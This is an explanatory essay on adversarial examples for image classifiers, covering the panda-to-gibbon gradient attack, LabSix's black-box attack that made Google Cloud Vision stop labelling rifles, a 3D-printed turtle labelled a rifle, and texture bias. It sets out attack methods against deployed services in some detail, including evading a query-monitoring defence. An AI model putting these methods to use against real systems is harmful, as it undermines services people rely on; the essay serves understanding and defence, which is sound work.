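# Mistaking a rifle for a helicopter: what the errors of image classifiers show about machine understanding

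## How a classifier chooses a label, and what a wrong label could show

An image classifier is a program that takes the pixel values of an image and returns a score for each label on a fixed list, such as "panda", "school bus" or "rifle". Nearly all classifiers of the last decade are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic. Training on labelled photographs sets their millions of adjustable numbers, called weights. On some sets of test photographs they do as well as people. Since 2013, though, researchers have collected many images that these programs get badly wrong, often with near-certain scores, but that most people find easy. In one well-known case, a commercial Google system labelled a photograph of rifles as a helicopter after researchers had made small changes to the pixels.

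Critics cite such errors as evidence that the programs do not understand what they label. The strength of that evidence depends on what a classifier does with an image.

### From pixels to probabilities

A digital photograph is a table of numbers. Each pixel has three, for red, green and blue. An ordinary image file stores them as whole numbers from 0 to 255, and software often rescales them to lie between 0 and 1. If a photograph is shrunk to 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, the network receives only the resulting 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers.

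The simplest classifier is a linear one. For each label, it has one weight per input value. It multiplies each value by its weight, adds up the products and adds a constant. Slides from Stanford CS231n (2025), a university course on computer vision, give an example with a four-pixel image whose values are 56, 231, 24 and 2. The weights for "dog" are 1.5, 1.3, 2.1 and 0 and the constant is 3.2, so the dog score is 84 + 300.3 + 50.4 + 0 + 3.2 = 437.9. The cat score for the same image is −96.8. A deep network has many layers of such weighted sums, with a simple non-linear step between them, such as setting negative results to zero. Like the linear classifier, it produces one score per label. A network for ImageNet, the photograph collection used in many of this field's experiments, typically returns 1,000 scores.

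Raw scores have no natural scale, so a last step called softmax turns them into probabilities. If z₁, z₂ and so on are the scores, the probability of label k is

p(k) = exp(z_k) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(z_K))

where K is the number of labels. Scores of 3, 1 and 0 become 84.4%, 11.4% and 4.2%. Adding 10 to all three scores would change nothing, because only the gaps between scores count. The classifier returns the label with the highest probability, and that probability is its confidence.

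Measurement can show whether a classifier's 80% confidence can be treated as a probability. A classifier is well calibrated if, out of 100 predictions at 80% confidence, about 80 are right. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) compared a five-layer network of 1990s design with a 110-layer one on the same collection of small photographs. The old network's average confidence was close to its accuracy. The new one was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy. This is partly because training rewards a network for placing probability on the correct label. Once the network gets almost every training image right, it can still improve its training score by pushing those probabilities closer to 100%.

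Later networks are better calibrated. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) reports that in some newer families, calibration worsens so slowly as the test images become less like the training data that the loss of accuracy probably matters more. But calibration is an average over many images, so it doesn't show that a network's confidence is reliable for a single image chosen because the network gets it wrong.

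The probabilities also have to add up to 100%, and the standard classifier has no entry for "none of these", so it returns a label even for television static or a photograph of something not on its list. Its output could show doubt only if the probability were spread thinly across the labels, in the extreme case 0.1% on each of 1,000. The blog post *Breaking Linear Classifiers on ImageNet* points out that nothing in the ordinary training objective enforces this.

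The forced choice only partly explains these errors. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) fed random noise to a network trained on handwritten digits and counted an error whenever it assigned any digit a probability above 50%. With softmax, the error rate was 98.35%. When they instead gave the network a separate yes-or-no output for each digit, so that it could reject all ten, the error rate fell only to 68%.

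### Four kinds of input, and one definition

The literature on these errors deals with four kinds of input, and an argument that works for one may fail for another.

Researchers have studied slightly perturbed photographs the most. To make one, someone takes a real photograph that the classifier labels correctly and changes many of its pixel values by amounts too small for a person to notice. The rifle photograph is an example. A fooling image is a pattern in which people see no object but which a classifier confidently labels as one, so no label on the classifier's list is correct. Altered physical objects are printed or painted so that a classifier mislabels photographs of them. The alteration has to work from different angles and distances and in different light, and people can often see it, though they still recognise the object. Classifiers can also mislabel unaltered photographs of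 ordinary things in unusual poses or places, or of kinds that were rare in the training data.

In *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples*, a popular article on misconceptions about the subject, Goodfellow grants that adversarial examples are very unlikely to occur naturally; an adversary, such as a spammer, has to produce them, whereas unusual photographs can arise without one. A critic who worries about reliability in daily use will therefore care mostly about the unusual photographs, while one who wants to know what a network has learned may get more out of adversarial examples, because the experimenter controls exactly what changed in the image.

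"Adversarial example" itself has a broad and a narrow use. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) quotes the broad one, which takes in any input that an attacker has "intentionally designed" to cause a mistake, painted objects included. Most experiments rely on a narrower definition that allows exact measurement. Let x be an image written as a list of numbers between 0 and 1, let f(x) be the label that the classifier returns, and suppose that this label is correct. Choose a perturbation budget ε, the most that any single value may change. Then x + δ is an adversarial example if

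- no entry of δ is larger than ε in either direction,
- every value of x + δ still lies between 0 and 1, and
- f(x + δ) differs from f(x).

That describes an untargeted attack, in which any wrong label will do. In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses a wrong label t in advance, and the last condition becomes f(x + δ) = t. The review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) formulates the targeted attack as a search among all the images in the small box around x for the one with the lowest loss for t. This loss is a number that measures how far the network's output is from t.

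This definition depends on human judgment, though it doesn't mention people, because it assumes that a change within ε doesn't alter the correct label. Nobody will dispute that for a tiny ε, but it is false for a large one, because with ε = 1 the attacker may replace the panda with a gibbon.

### Ostriches and a panda

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) introduced the name "adversarial examples". The researchers chose a wrong label first, then looked for the smallest change to an image, in straight-line distance, that would produce it. One network they tested was AlexNet, a well-known ImageNet classifier. They made near-identical copies of randomly chosen photographs that AlexNet had labelled correctly, and it labelled every copy shown in the paper "ostrich, Struthio camelus". Over 64 examples, the average distortion was 0.0065 on a pixel scale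 from 0 to 1, which is less than two of the 255 steps in an image file.

Random noise has a much weaker effect. Szegedy and colleagues added noise with a standard deviation of 1 to handwritten digits, which made them hardly readable, and the classifier still labeled 51% of them correctly. Directed changes about one-sixteenth that size reduced its accuracy to zero.

The attack also did not depend on a quirk of a single network. The team split 60,000 training digits into two halves and trained networks on each. They built perturbations against a network trained on one half, then tried them on a network of the same design trained on the other. At their original size, the perturbations gave the second network an error rate of 5.9%, not much above its usual rate. Scaled up to an average size of 0.1, they raised it to 43%, compared with less than 3% for random noise of the same size. This transfer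 matters in practice because an attacker can build examples on their own network and use them against a system whose workings they cannot inspect.

The picture that made the subject famous came a year later, when Goodfellow and colleagues attacked GoogLeNet, another ImageNet network, with a much quicker method. Training a network means holding an image fixed and asking, for each weight, whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss. The same calculation runs just as well with the weights held fixed, and then it gives the answer for each input value. The answers form the gradient. The fast gradient sign method looks only at the sign of each entry and moves every value by ε in the direction that raises the loss:

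δ = ε · sign(gradient of the loss with respect to x)

One pass is enough to change the label. GoogLeNet labelled the original photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence and the altered one "gibbon" with 99.3%, according to the caption under the reprint in *Convolutional neural networks*, an overview for radiologists. The change to each pixel was limited to 0.007, roughly the smallest step that an ordinary image file can record. Goodfellow notes that this was too small to survive in the published image. The network took its input as finer-grained decimal numbers, and anyone who saves the altered panda as an ordinary file gets the original back. The result is still valid as a demonstration about the network, but it would have failed as a practical attack, and a real attacker has to make a somewhat larger change.

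### How changes too small to see add up

Szegedy and colleagues guessed that adversarial examples lie in tiny, improbable pockets scattered among normal images, and that these pockets exist because deep networks are so irregular. Goodfellow and colleagues argued nearly the opposite, that the networks are too regular. They started from the linear classifier.

A linear score is a sum of products, so changing the image by δ changes the score by the sum of each weight times the change in its input value. The attacker raises a value by ε where its weight is positive and lowers it by ε where its weight is negative, so every change raises the score. If there are n input values and the average size of a weight is m, the score rises by ε × m × n. The budget doesn't limit n, so even a small ε can change the score a lot when the image has many input values.

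*Breaking Linear Classifiers on ImageNet* gives an example small enough to check by hand. It has ten inputs, each with a weight of +1 or −1, and a score of −3, which gives the label a probability of about 5%. Moving each input by 0.5 in the direction that raises the score adds 5 in total, so the score rises to 2 and the probability to 88%.

A change of 0.5 is not small beside inputs that range from 1 to 5 in size, but a photograph has so many inputs that a small change to each can move the score a lot. Suppose there are 150,528 input values, every weight has size 0.01, and every value changes by 0.01, which is about two and a half steps out of 255. Each weight times its change then has size 0.0001. If all these products have the same sign, the score moves by 150,528 × 0.0001, or about 15. If the signs of the changes are random, most of the products cancel. The typical total grows only with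 the square root of the number of products, which is about 388 here, so the score typically moves by about 0.04.

Now suppose there are two labels, and the score is the gap between them, starting at 5 in favour of the right one.

| Change to the image | Gap afterwards | Right label | Wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 99.3% | 0.7% |
| 0.01 per value, random signs | about 5 | about 99.3% | about 0.7% |
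| 0.01 per value, all signs against the right label | −10 | 0.005% | 99.995% |

The two altered images differ from the original by the same amount at every value. Real weights vary in size, so the figures are only an illustration, but the ratio of 388 between the effects of aligned and random changes comes from the number of inputs rather than the 0.01s, and it grows with the resolution of the image.

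Linear classifiers do fail in this way. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, with an error rate of 1.6%. When they altered the images using the fast gradient sign method with a budget of 0.25, the error rate rose to 99%. These digits are almost pure black and white, so people can still read them easily after a change of this size. A deeper network trained on all ten digits got 89.4% of the altered images wrong at the same budget, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its errors.

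The high confidence has a related cause. A linear score keeps rising as an image moves away from the training data, and softmax turns a wide gap between scores into near certainty. Goodfellow and colleagues also tried a radial basis function network, whose output peaks around one stored point and falls off in all directions. It still got 55.4% of the altered digits wrong, but its average confidence in those mistakes was 1.2%, against 60.6% on clean digits. So a classifier can make errors without being confident in them. However, such networks generalise poorly, and deeper versions whose output fell off enough to resist the attack could not fit even their training data.

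Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues held that they are close enough to linear around any given image for the argument to apply. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this directly by computing where a network's output stops following one straight line and starts following another. Normal images and their altered versions lay on different linear pieces, and there were more breaks in the direction of the attack than in a random direction. These results count against the assumption as first stated. They weaken the arithmetic less, because many small pushes can add up even when the output does not follow a single straight line, and an attack that follows the gradient for one step does work.

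Recent theory supports the more modest reading. In *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, Daniely and Mehalel (2026) studied convolutional networks, the type most used for images, with random, untrained weights. They proved that, with high probability, a single gradient step flips the label. The size of the step is of the order of the image's length divided by the square root of the number of inputs. For 150,528 inputs, that is about a quarter of one per cent of the image's length, multiplied by a constant that depends on the network. The proof covers networks of fixed depth with smooth non-linear steps, which excludes the most common kind of non-linear step. Still, a network with random weights has learned nothing and already has the weakness, so some of the vulnerability may come from having so many inputs rather than from a mistaken idea about pandas.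 Other researchers explain the errors by what networks learn from their data, and both explanations may be right.

### What "it does not understand" might mean

Researchers discussed understanding from the start. Goodfellow and colleagues wrote that classifiers with excellent test results had not learned "the true underlying concepts" and had built a "Potemkin village" that looks sound only on naturally occurring data. In the same paper, they called the criticism of deep networks somewhat misguided, because a deep network, unlike a shallow linear one, can at least represent a function that resists small perturbations, although standard training does not require it to learn one. A critic who treats what these networks had failed to learn as a limit on what they could learn will overstate the case. Even when said of a particular trained network, "it does not understand" can mean at least three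 things.

A wrong label can mean that the system uses the wrong cues. Perhaps the network gets pandas right from the texture of the fur or the bamboo behind them, which go with pandas in the training photographs but do not make an animal a panda. An experimenter can test this by separating the cue from the object and checking which of them the label follows. The altered panda image is poor evidence here, because the fur, shape and bamboo are all still in place, and any cue that changed is one that people cannot see.

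The complaint may instead be that the system's concept has the wrong boundaries. Every possible image can be treated as a point in a space with 150,528 dimensions, and "panda" as a region in that space. The region contains most photographs of pandas, but its edge passes very close to nearly all of them, and it may also include images of static. This is the fault that the arithmetic describes. Anyone who makes this complaint concedes that the system has some concept of a panda, since we don't conclude that a person who calls a whale a fish has no idea what a fish is.

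Wrong labels alone can hardly establish the most sweeping charge against a classifier, that it has no concept of a panda, only a column of numbers that people have agreed to read as "panda". The classifier for 3s and 7s consists of 785 numbers, and few people would say it has a concept of seven. A deep network fails under the same attack, which suggests that it may lack concepts too, but two systems can share a weakness and differ in nearly everything else. To conclude from the error that the concept is missing, the critic also has to assume something about what having a concept requires. The panda error is decisive if a concept requires getting right every image that people find easy, but it has no bearing if a concept requires only sorting things reliably under ordinary conditions.

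## The rifles that Google's system labelled a helicopter

Researchers could make the ostrich and panda images because they had the networks' weights and could calculate the gradient. Companies that sell image labelling keep their weights secret. In December 2017, four students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) reported in *Query-efficient Black-box Adversarial Examples* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2017) that they had fooled the Google Cloud Vision API even though its weights were secret. The API labels any image sent to it over the internet. The students altered a photograph of rifles, among other images, and the press reported that Google's system labelled it a helicopter.

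The press reports mostly left out how that label came about, which makes a difference to what anyone can conclude from it.

### What the attackers could see

For each image they sent, the attackers got back up to ten labels, depending on the image, each with a score. They could not see the network's weights or design, and they knew nothing about its training photographs. Google did not publish the set of possible labels, which the team estimated at several thousand. The scores were hard to use because they seemed to be neither probabilities nor logits (the raw scores that go into softmax). The students, who called their group LabSix, announced the work in the post *Partial Information Attacks on Real-world AI* (2017), which calls the scores "uninterpretable".

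Researchers call an attack that uses only a system's answers a black-box attack. Many earlier attackers had made images that fooled a network of their own and relied on those images to fool the target too. This method, called transfer, is unreliable when the attacker wants one particular wrong label. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018), a reworked version of the paper, cites an attempt on Clarifai, a similar service, in which only 18% of the targeted examples transferred. The students therefore tried to estimate the gradient of the system they were attacking.

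### A gradient from answers alone

The obvious way to find a gradient without the weights is to change each input value slightly in turn, get the new score and note the difference. The ImageNet network in the team's main tests takes images of 299 × 299 pixels with three colour values each, or 268,203 input values. At two queries per value, one gradient takes 536,406 queries, and an attack needs many gradients.

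The students instead used a method called natural evolution strategies, which changes all the values at once, at random. It works like this:

1. Draw a list u of random numbers, one for each input value, from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1.
2. Make two noisy copies of the image, x + σu and x − σu, where σ is a small number. The 2018 settings use 0.001.
3. Ask the system for the score of the label of interest on both copies, and multiply u by the difference between the two scores.
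4. Repeat with fresh noise and average the results.

With n such pairs, and with P(x) for the score of the chosen label on image x, the estimate is

gradient ≈ (1 / 2nσ) · Σ [P(x + σuᵢ) − P(x − σuᵢ)] · uᵢ

For small σ, each difference in square brackets is about 2σ times a sum with one term per input value, which is that value's entry in the true gradient times its own random number. Multiplying this sum by one value's random number and averaging over many draws leaves only that value's gradient entry. This is because the square of its random number averages 1, while its products with the other random numbers are positive as often as negative and cancel.

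An image with only two input values shows the cancellation exactly. Suppose the true gradient is 3 for one value and −1 for the other, and each random number is either +1 or −1 to keep the sums easy. The draw (1, 1) changes the score at a rate of 3 − 1 = 2, so it contributes (2, 2). The draw (1, −1) changes it at a rate of 3 + 1 = 4, so it contributes (4, −4). The average is (3, −1), which is the true gradient.

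In a real attack, the cancellation is far from complete. The 2018 settings use 50 noisy images per estimate for a gradient with 268,203 entries, so each estimate is very rough. The attack can still work because it uses only the sign of each entry and takes many steps. Each step moves every input value by a fixed amount in the estimated direction, then pulls back any value that is more than ε from the original image. The wrong signs partly undo the right ones, but as long as more signs are right than wrong, the remaining small changes add up across the image. In *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) cite earlier findings that an attacker who gets the signs right for only the largest 20–30% of the entries can succeed more than 70% of the time.

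In the Fortune article *How Google AI Was Tricked Into Thinking This Photo of Machine Guns*, Morris (2017) compared the attack to brute-force password guessing. The comparison is misleading because a password check returns only yes or no, so a wrong guess brings the attacker no closer, whereas the classifier's scores show after every query whether the image has moved in a useful direction. The students learned only which small changes to one image raise or lower the score, not how the system works inside.

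Before turning to Google, the team tested the method on Inception V3, a public ImageNet network, treating its weights as secret. They took 1,000 random test images, drew a random wrong label for each, and allowed a budget of 0.05 and up to a million queries. The attack produced the chosen label for 99.2% of the images, with 24,780 queries on average. When it had access to only the ten highest-ranked labels, which is closer to the conditions on Google's system, it still succeeded for 95.5% but needed 104,342 queries on average. The 2018 version restricts this access further.

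| What the attacker sees | Success | Queries per image |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of all 1,000 labels (2017) | 99.2% | 24,780 (mean) |
| Probabilities of the top ten labels (2017) | 95.5% | 104,342 (mean) |
| The top label and its probability (2018) | 93.6% | 49,624 (median) |
| The top label only (2018, 100 images) | 90% | 2.7 million (median) |

The means and medians are not comparable, since a few difficult images pull the mean up. With all the probabilities visible, the median in the 2018 version is 11,550, less than half the earlier mean. The bottom row still shows how much the scores help an attacker. Without them, the students had to add noise to the image repeatedly, count how often the wrong label remained, and use that count in place of a score.

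### The rifles

The Google service labelled the unaltered photograph correctly, with several gun-related labels, among them "weapon" and "firearm". Ilyas and colleagues carried out an untargeted attack on this photograph. They defined the loss as the highest score the service gave to any label close in meaning to "gun", and used the estimated gradient to lower it, within a perturbation budget of 0.1. They included the whole group of labels because an attack on "rifle" alone could leave "firearm" at the top of the list. They did not want to count that as an error, just as they would not count labelling a tabby as a Persian cat.

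This loss does not target the helicopter label. The attack succeeds once the gun-like labels are gone, whatever replaces them, and the caption under the altered photograph states only that the service no longer returns the original class. The helicopter label became famous through press coverage. Morris wrote that the service had been led to label four machine guns as "probably a helicopter", and LabSix's *Press*, the group's list of its coverage, links to a WIRED headline about a rifle and a helicopter. The students did not correct that headline, so the service very likely did return the label.

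The students wanted only to get rid of the gun labels. They did not choose "helicopter" as the replacement, although headlines about fooling an AI into thinking that a rifle was a helicopter suggest that they did. They did not draw it at random either. The story is easy to confuse with another of their experiments, in which a classifier labelled their plastic turtle a rifle. Athalye, one of the four, told Digital Trends that the target labels in that experiment were "chosen uniformly at random".

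Ilyas and colleagues do not discuss why the label was "helicopter". A later attack on the same service shows one way an untargeted attack can produce a particular wrong label. In *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, Guo, Gardner and colleagues (2019) altered a photograph of camera equipment. The service had labelled the original "Camera Accessory" at 87%, but also "Gun" at 61% and "Weapon" at 53%. After the attack pushed down the top three labels, "Weapon" and "Gun" led the list at 94% each. The attack had raised the scores of wrong labels that the service already gave the original photograph.

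If "helicopter" was likewise a weak runner-up for the rifles, the label would reflect the system's ordinary associations, perhaps between one kind of dark metal object and another. If it was not, the label only records which region the search happened to enter when it left the region for guns. Either way, the experiment is poor evidence that the system confuses rifles with helicopters, because such a confusion should also appear in ordinary photographs, and the service labelled this one correctly until the students altered it. The experiment does show that a commercial product returned none of the correct labels for an image very close to a photograph of rifles, and still of rifles to any human viewer. That supports the complaint that the boundaries of the system's concept are in the wrong place more than it supports the idea that the system had no concept of a rifle.

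### The skiers and the dog

The students did carry out a targeted attack on Google's service, using a photograph of skiers. In the 2018 version, they say they chose the target label, "dog", arbitrarily. The method they used for the rifles would not have worked here, because the service did not include "dog" in the list it returned for the skiers, so there was no dog score to increase.

They avoided this problem by starting with a photograph of a dog that the service labelled correctly. The attack then alternates between two steps. First it slightly tightens a limit on how far each pixel value may differ from the photograph of the skiers, so that the picture looks more like skiers. Then it uses the estimated gradient to raise the score for "dog" before that label can drop off the list. If a tightening would lose the label, the attack goes back and tries a smaller one. In the settings for the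 ImageNet tests, the limit starts at 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. For the skiers it ended at 0.1, with "dog" at the top of the list. MIT CSAIL's *Fooling Google's image-recognition AI 1000x faster*, a statement from the students' laboratory, describes the experiment as turning an image of a dog into a photograph of two people skiing while the label stays the same.

The 2018 version keeps this example and drops the rifles, probably because it defines its task as targeted attacks only. It also gives the whole list that the service returned for the altered skiers:

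| Label | Score |
|---|---|
| Dog | 91% |
| Dog Like Mammal | 87% |
| Snow | 84% |
| Arctic | 70% |
| Winter | 67% |
| Ice | 65% |
| Fun | 60% |
| Freezing | 60% |
| Glacial Landform | 50% |

These scores add up to 634%, so they cannot be softmax probabilities for competing labels. The service can give "dog" and "snow" high scores at the same time. Nobody outside Google could tell how often a label with a score of 91% is right, so it would be a mistake to read that score as 91% certainty that the picture shows a dog. The same caution applies to the "probably" in the helicopter story. The published evidence does not settle whether the errors of Google's service were confident, as GoogLeNet's error with the panda was.

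The list is also less absurd than the headline version. The attack replaced the skiers with a dog in the labels, but six of the nine labels still correctly describe snow and cold. "Dog Like Mammal" rose along with "Dog", although the attack aimed only at "Dog". Perhaps the network's internal features for the two labels overlap, so that pushing the image towards one also pushes it towards the other, or perhaps Google's software adds the broader category whenever it finds the narrower one.

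The altered image calls for further caution because it began as a photograph of a dog. The attack forces each pixel value to within 0.1 of its value in the skiers photograph, but pixels that were brighter or darker in the dog photograph can stay slightly so, and a faint imprint of the dog may survive. Later gradient steps change that imprint, but neither version of the paper separates the effect of the imprint from the effect of those steps. Someone could therefore argue that the service detected this remnant of the dog. The rifle attack started from the rifle photograph, so it could not leave a similar imprint of a helicopter, and it may be cleaner evidence about machine understanding.

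### How visible is a budget of 0.1?

Morris called the changes to the guns "imperceptible to humans". The attack adjusts every pixel value at every step, which normally alters nearly all the pixels, so MIT CSAIL was wrong to describe it as changing "a few pixels".

Whether the changes were imperceptible depends on how large they could be. The students used pixel values between 0 and 1, so a budget of 0.1 allows a change of about 25 of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file. A mid-grey value of 128 could become anything from 103 to 153. This budget is twice the one in the team's own ImageNet tests and about 14 times the change that made a classifier label the panda a gibbon. *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (Cai, Song and colleagues, 2022) describes 16 steps as a common budget and reports an attack on Google's system that used only 12.

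Attacks that follow the sign of the gradient tend to change many pixel values by the full amount allowed, though an image can stay well below that limit. Neither version of the paper reports the average change in the Google images, or reports showing the images to people. A change of 25 steps can be hard to spot in a busy part of a photograph, such as gravel or foliage, but on smooth snow or a plain background it would usually look like coarse grain. "Imperceptible" is therefore too strong for these two images. It is safer to say that the changes do not stop people from recognising the rifles or the skiers, which is enough for the argument about understanding. LabSix put the original and altered images online so that readers could inspect them and run them through Google's demonstration page.

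The number of images is a bigger limitation than the grain. The ImageNet figures come from 1,000 photographs, while for Google the students show only one untargeted and one targeted example. They don't report a success rate for the service or how many queries the two images took. Two examples are enough to prove that such images exist for a deployed system and that an outsider can find them. Later studies had to address how common such images are and how much effort it takes to find them.

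### Later attacks on the same service

Guo and colleagues found that an attacker doesn't need to estimate a gradient. Their method picks a direction at random from a fixed set, such as a smooth wave pattern across the whole image, and adds a little of it. If this lowers the score the attacker wants to reduce, the method keeps the change. Otherwise, it tries subtracting the pattern instead. On a public ImageNet network, either adding or subtracting lowered the correct label's probability for 98% of the wave patterns they sampled.

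On Google Cloud Vision, they tried to remove the top three labels the service had returned for the original image. They succeeded for 70% of 50 random images after 5,000 calls, compared with 25% for the strongest rival method they tested. Google charged $1.50 per 1,000 images at the time, so 5,000 calls cost $7.50. The researchers estimated that older methods might cost up to $150 for one image.

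Three years later, Cai and colleagues needed very few queries because they did most of the work offline, on 20 public ImageNet networks. Their program builds one perturbation against a weighted mixture of all 20, sends the altered image to the target, and uses the answer only to adjust the weights. It therefore searches over 20 numbers, while the earlier attacks searched over hundreds of thousands. On 100 images that Google's service had labelled correctly, the program changed the top label for 91% with an average of 2.9 queries.

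The drop from 5,000 calls to three is partly due to an easier test. Cai and colleagues counted any change of the top label as a success, so a switch from "skiing" to "ski" would pass. It would have failed in the rifle experiment, where the students had ruled out labels with a similar meaning. Still, an attack that needs about three answers from Google is mostly exploiting weaknesses that Google's network shares with public ones, even though Google's label set is very different from ImageNet's and the team knew nothing about how the network was trained. The rifle experiment could not show that these weaknesses are shared. Because they are, the rifle error is unlikely to be peculiar to one company's product.

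Tests since 2025 suggest that the problem remains. In *Everywhere Attack*, Zeng, Cui and colleagues (2025) altered images to make a network give a chosen wrong label, without querying that network first. Because different networks respond to evidence for the same label in different parts of a picture, they added such evidence to many parts at once. With a budget of 16 steps, this raised the success rate of transfer between public networks, and they report that the advantage also held on Google Cloud Vision. *GreedyPixel* (2025) describes attacks on Google's service and Amazon's Rekognition that lowered the score of the correct label, sometimes to zero, but it gives only selected examples and no success rate for either service.

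Other companies' services have the same weakness. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling* (2025) reports tests of the general labelling services of Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and Huawei. Even on unaltered images, they were right only about 60% of the time on average, and five existing attack methods reduced this to between 23% and 36%.

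A provider could hide the scores, or watch for customers who send thousands of nearly identical pictures. Liu and colleagues report an attack that needs only the top label and works on commercial services. They also tested it against Blacklight, a defence designed to recognise an attack from its sequence of queries, and Blacklight detected none of their attacks.

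## A turtle labelled a rifle, and the weight given to texture

The altered rifle photograph existed only as a file, so Google's service received exactly the pixel values the attackers had computed. Nobody has that much control over a photograph of a real object, because the angle, distance and light vary and the camera adds noise. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues, 2017) cites two earlier teams who found that altered images often stop fooling classifiers after minor changes of this kind. One team wrote in its title that there was "no need to worry" about adversarial examples in the object detectors of self-driving cars. If that were right, the errors would also matter less to the argument about understanding, because an error that disappears when the camera moves slightly is weak evidence about what a network has learned.

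Athalye and colleagues at LabSix, the group behind the rifle photograph, 3D-printed a turtle with an altered surface pattern. A standard ImageNet network labelled it "rifle" in most of the photographs they took while walking around it.

### One pattern for many views

An ordinary attack raises the probability of a wrong label for one image. Athalye and colleagues raised the average over many simulated views of an object, a method they call Expectation Over Transformation. Let x be the original surface pattern and x′ the altered one. Let t be a random view, which wraps a pattern around the 3D model, rotates the model, lights it and places it on a plain background. The attack searches for the x′ that maximises

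average over t of [ log P(rifle | t(x′)) − λ · D(t(x′), t(x)) ]

Here P is the network's probability for the label, and D is the colour difference between the altered and the original object in the same view. The team measured D on a scale that roughly matches how different two colours look to people. A larger λ penalises visible changes more heavily.

Using the logarithm favours patterns that work from every angle. Suppose there are only two views, front and side. A pattern that gives "rifle" a probability of 99% from the front and 0.1% from the side scores (−0.01 − 6.91) / 2 = −3.46. A pattern that gives it 60% from both scores −0.51, which is much better.

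The attackers had the weights of the network, Inception V3, so they could calculate a gradient for each rendered picture. In a fixed pose, every pixel of the picture is a weighted sum of points on the surface pattern plus a constant, so the picture's gradient is easy to convert into one for the pattern. Each step averaged over 40 views, at least eight of them new. For the printed objects, the team also simulated camera noise, lighting from half to double the normal brightness, and the large colour errors of 3D printers.

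They first tried the method in simulation on ten 3D models with 20 random target labels each. On average, the network returned the target label for 83.4% of the views, though the rate varied a lot between pairs of model and label. Then they printed a turtle and a baseball and took 100 photographs of each.

| Printed object | Target label | Another wrong label | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turtle, target "rifle" | 82% | 16% | 2% |
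| Baseball, target "espresso" | 59% | 31% | 10% |

The network labelled unaltered prints of both objects correctly every time. In a caption, the team wrote that the turtle is classified as a rifle "at every viewpoint", but their own count was 82%. Two objects are also too few to estimate how well the method works on printed objects in general. But the turtle is enough to disprove the claim the team was answering, that changes of viewpoint protect a classifier.

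After "rifle", the network's most common labels for the turtle were "revolver", "holster" and "assault rifle", and it often labelled the baseball "coffee" or "bakery". A holster doesn't look much like a rifle, and a bakery doesn't look like a cup of espresso, but people photograph these things together or use similar words for them. The attack seems to have pushed each picture towards a family of related labels. A network that groups its labels this way has learned something about how guns and their accessories go together, which is slight evidence against the claim that it has no concepts at all.

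The turtle kept its shape, but changing its surface colours was enough to make the network label it a rifle. This fits the suspicion that these networks identify objects mainly by their surfaces, though it doesn't establish it. The attackers could change only the colours, so they couldn't test whether a change of shape would have worked as well. They also designed the pattern to fool one particular network, and it didn't have to resemble the metal or wood of a real rifle. A fairer test would use natural surfaces that weren't designed to cause an error.

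### A cat with elephant skin

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018), Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues made pictures that combined the shape of one kind of object with the texture of another, then had people and convolutional networks (CNNs) label them.

The researchers started with 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds, from 16 categories such as cat, clock and truck, and 48 pictures of textures. For an animal, the texture was a patch of skin or fur. For a manufactured object such as a bottle, it was usually a picture crowded with bottles. The four networks in the main test labelled all of these source pictures correctly. The researchers then combined the pictures by style transfer, a technique that adjusts an image until a neural network's responses to it match the layout of one picture and the overall statistics of another. The statistics record which small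 patterns occur together, but not where. The researchers made five images for each pairing of a shape category with a texture category, 1,280 in all, and left out of the analysis the 80 whose shape and texture came from the same category.

In the best-known example, the outline and features of a cat carry the cracked grey skin of an elephant. The network was ResNet-50, a common ImageNet classifier, and these were its top three labels for the two source pictures and the combination:

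| Picture | First label | Second label | Third label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elephant skin only | Indian elephant, 81.4% | Indri, 10.3% | Black swan, 8.2% |
| Ordinary cat photograph | Tabby cat, 71.1% | Grey fox, 17.3% | Siamese cat, 3.3% |
| Cat with elephant skin | Indian elephant, 63.9% | Indri, 26.4% | Black swan, 9.6% |

People call the combined picture a cat. ResNet-50 returned the same three labels, in the same order, as it had for the patch of skin alone. Those labels took up 99.9% of the probability, leaving at most about 0.1% for all kinds of cat combined. The cat's outline, including its ears and face, contributed almost nothing to the right answer.

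Shape bias turns such answers into one number. If a network gives the label of the shape n_s times and the label of the texture n_t times, then

shape bias = n_s / (n_s + n_t)

Suppose a network labels 1,200 images, choosing the shape for 240, the texture for 560 and something else for 400. Its shape bias is 240 / (240 + 560) = 30%, and the 400 other answers don't affect it. Small differences between published figures mean little, because researchers average their results differently. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025), for example, reports the median of the separate figures for each category.

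The ten people in the experiment saw each image for a fraction of a second, then clicked on one of 16 icons. Their shape bias was 95.9%, while the networks scored 42.9% (AlexNet), 31.2% (GoogLeNet), 22.1% (ResNet-50) and 17.2% (VGG-16). The researchers told a separate group of people to ignore the shapes and go by texture, but these people still often chose the shape.

### Repainting the training photographs

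The networks' reliance on texture might have come from their design or from their training photographs. To find out, Geirhos and colleagues repainted every photograph in ImageNet in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that its texture no longer predicted its label but its large shapes mostly survived. A ResNet-50 trained on these pictures had a shape bias of 81%, against 22% for the same design trained on ordinary photographs, so the design does not prevent a network from learning shapes.

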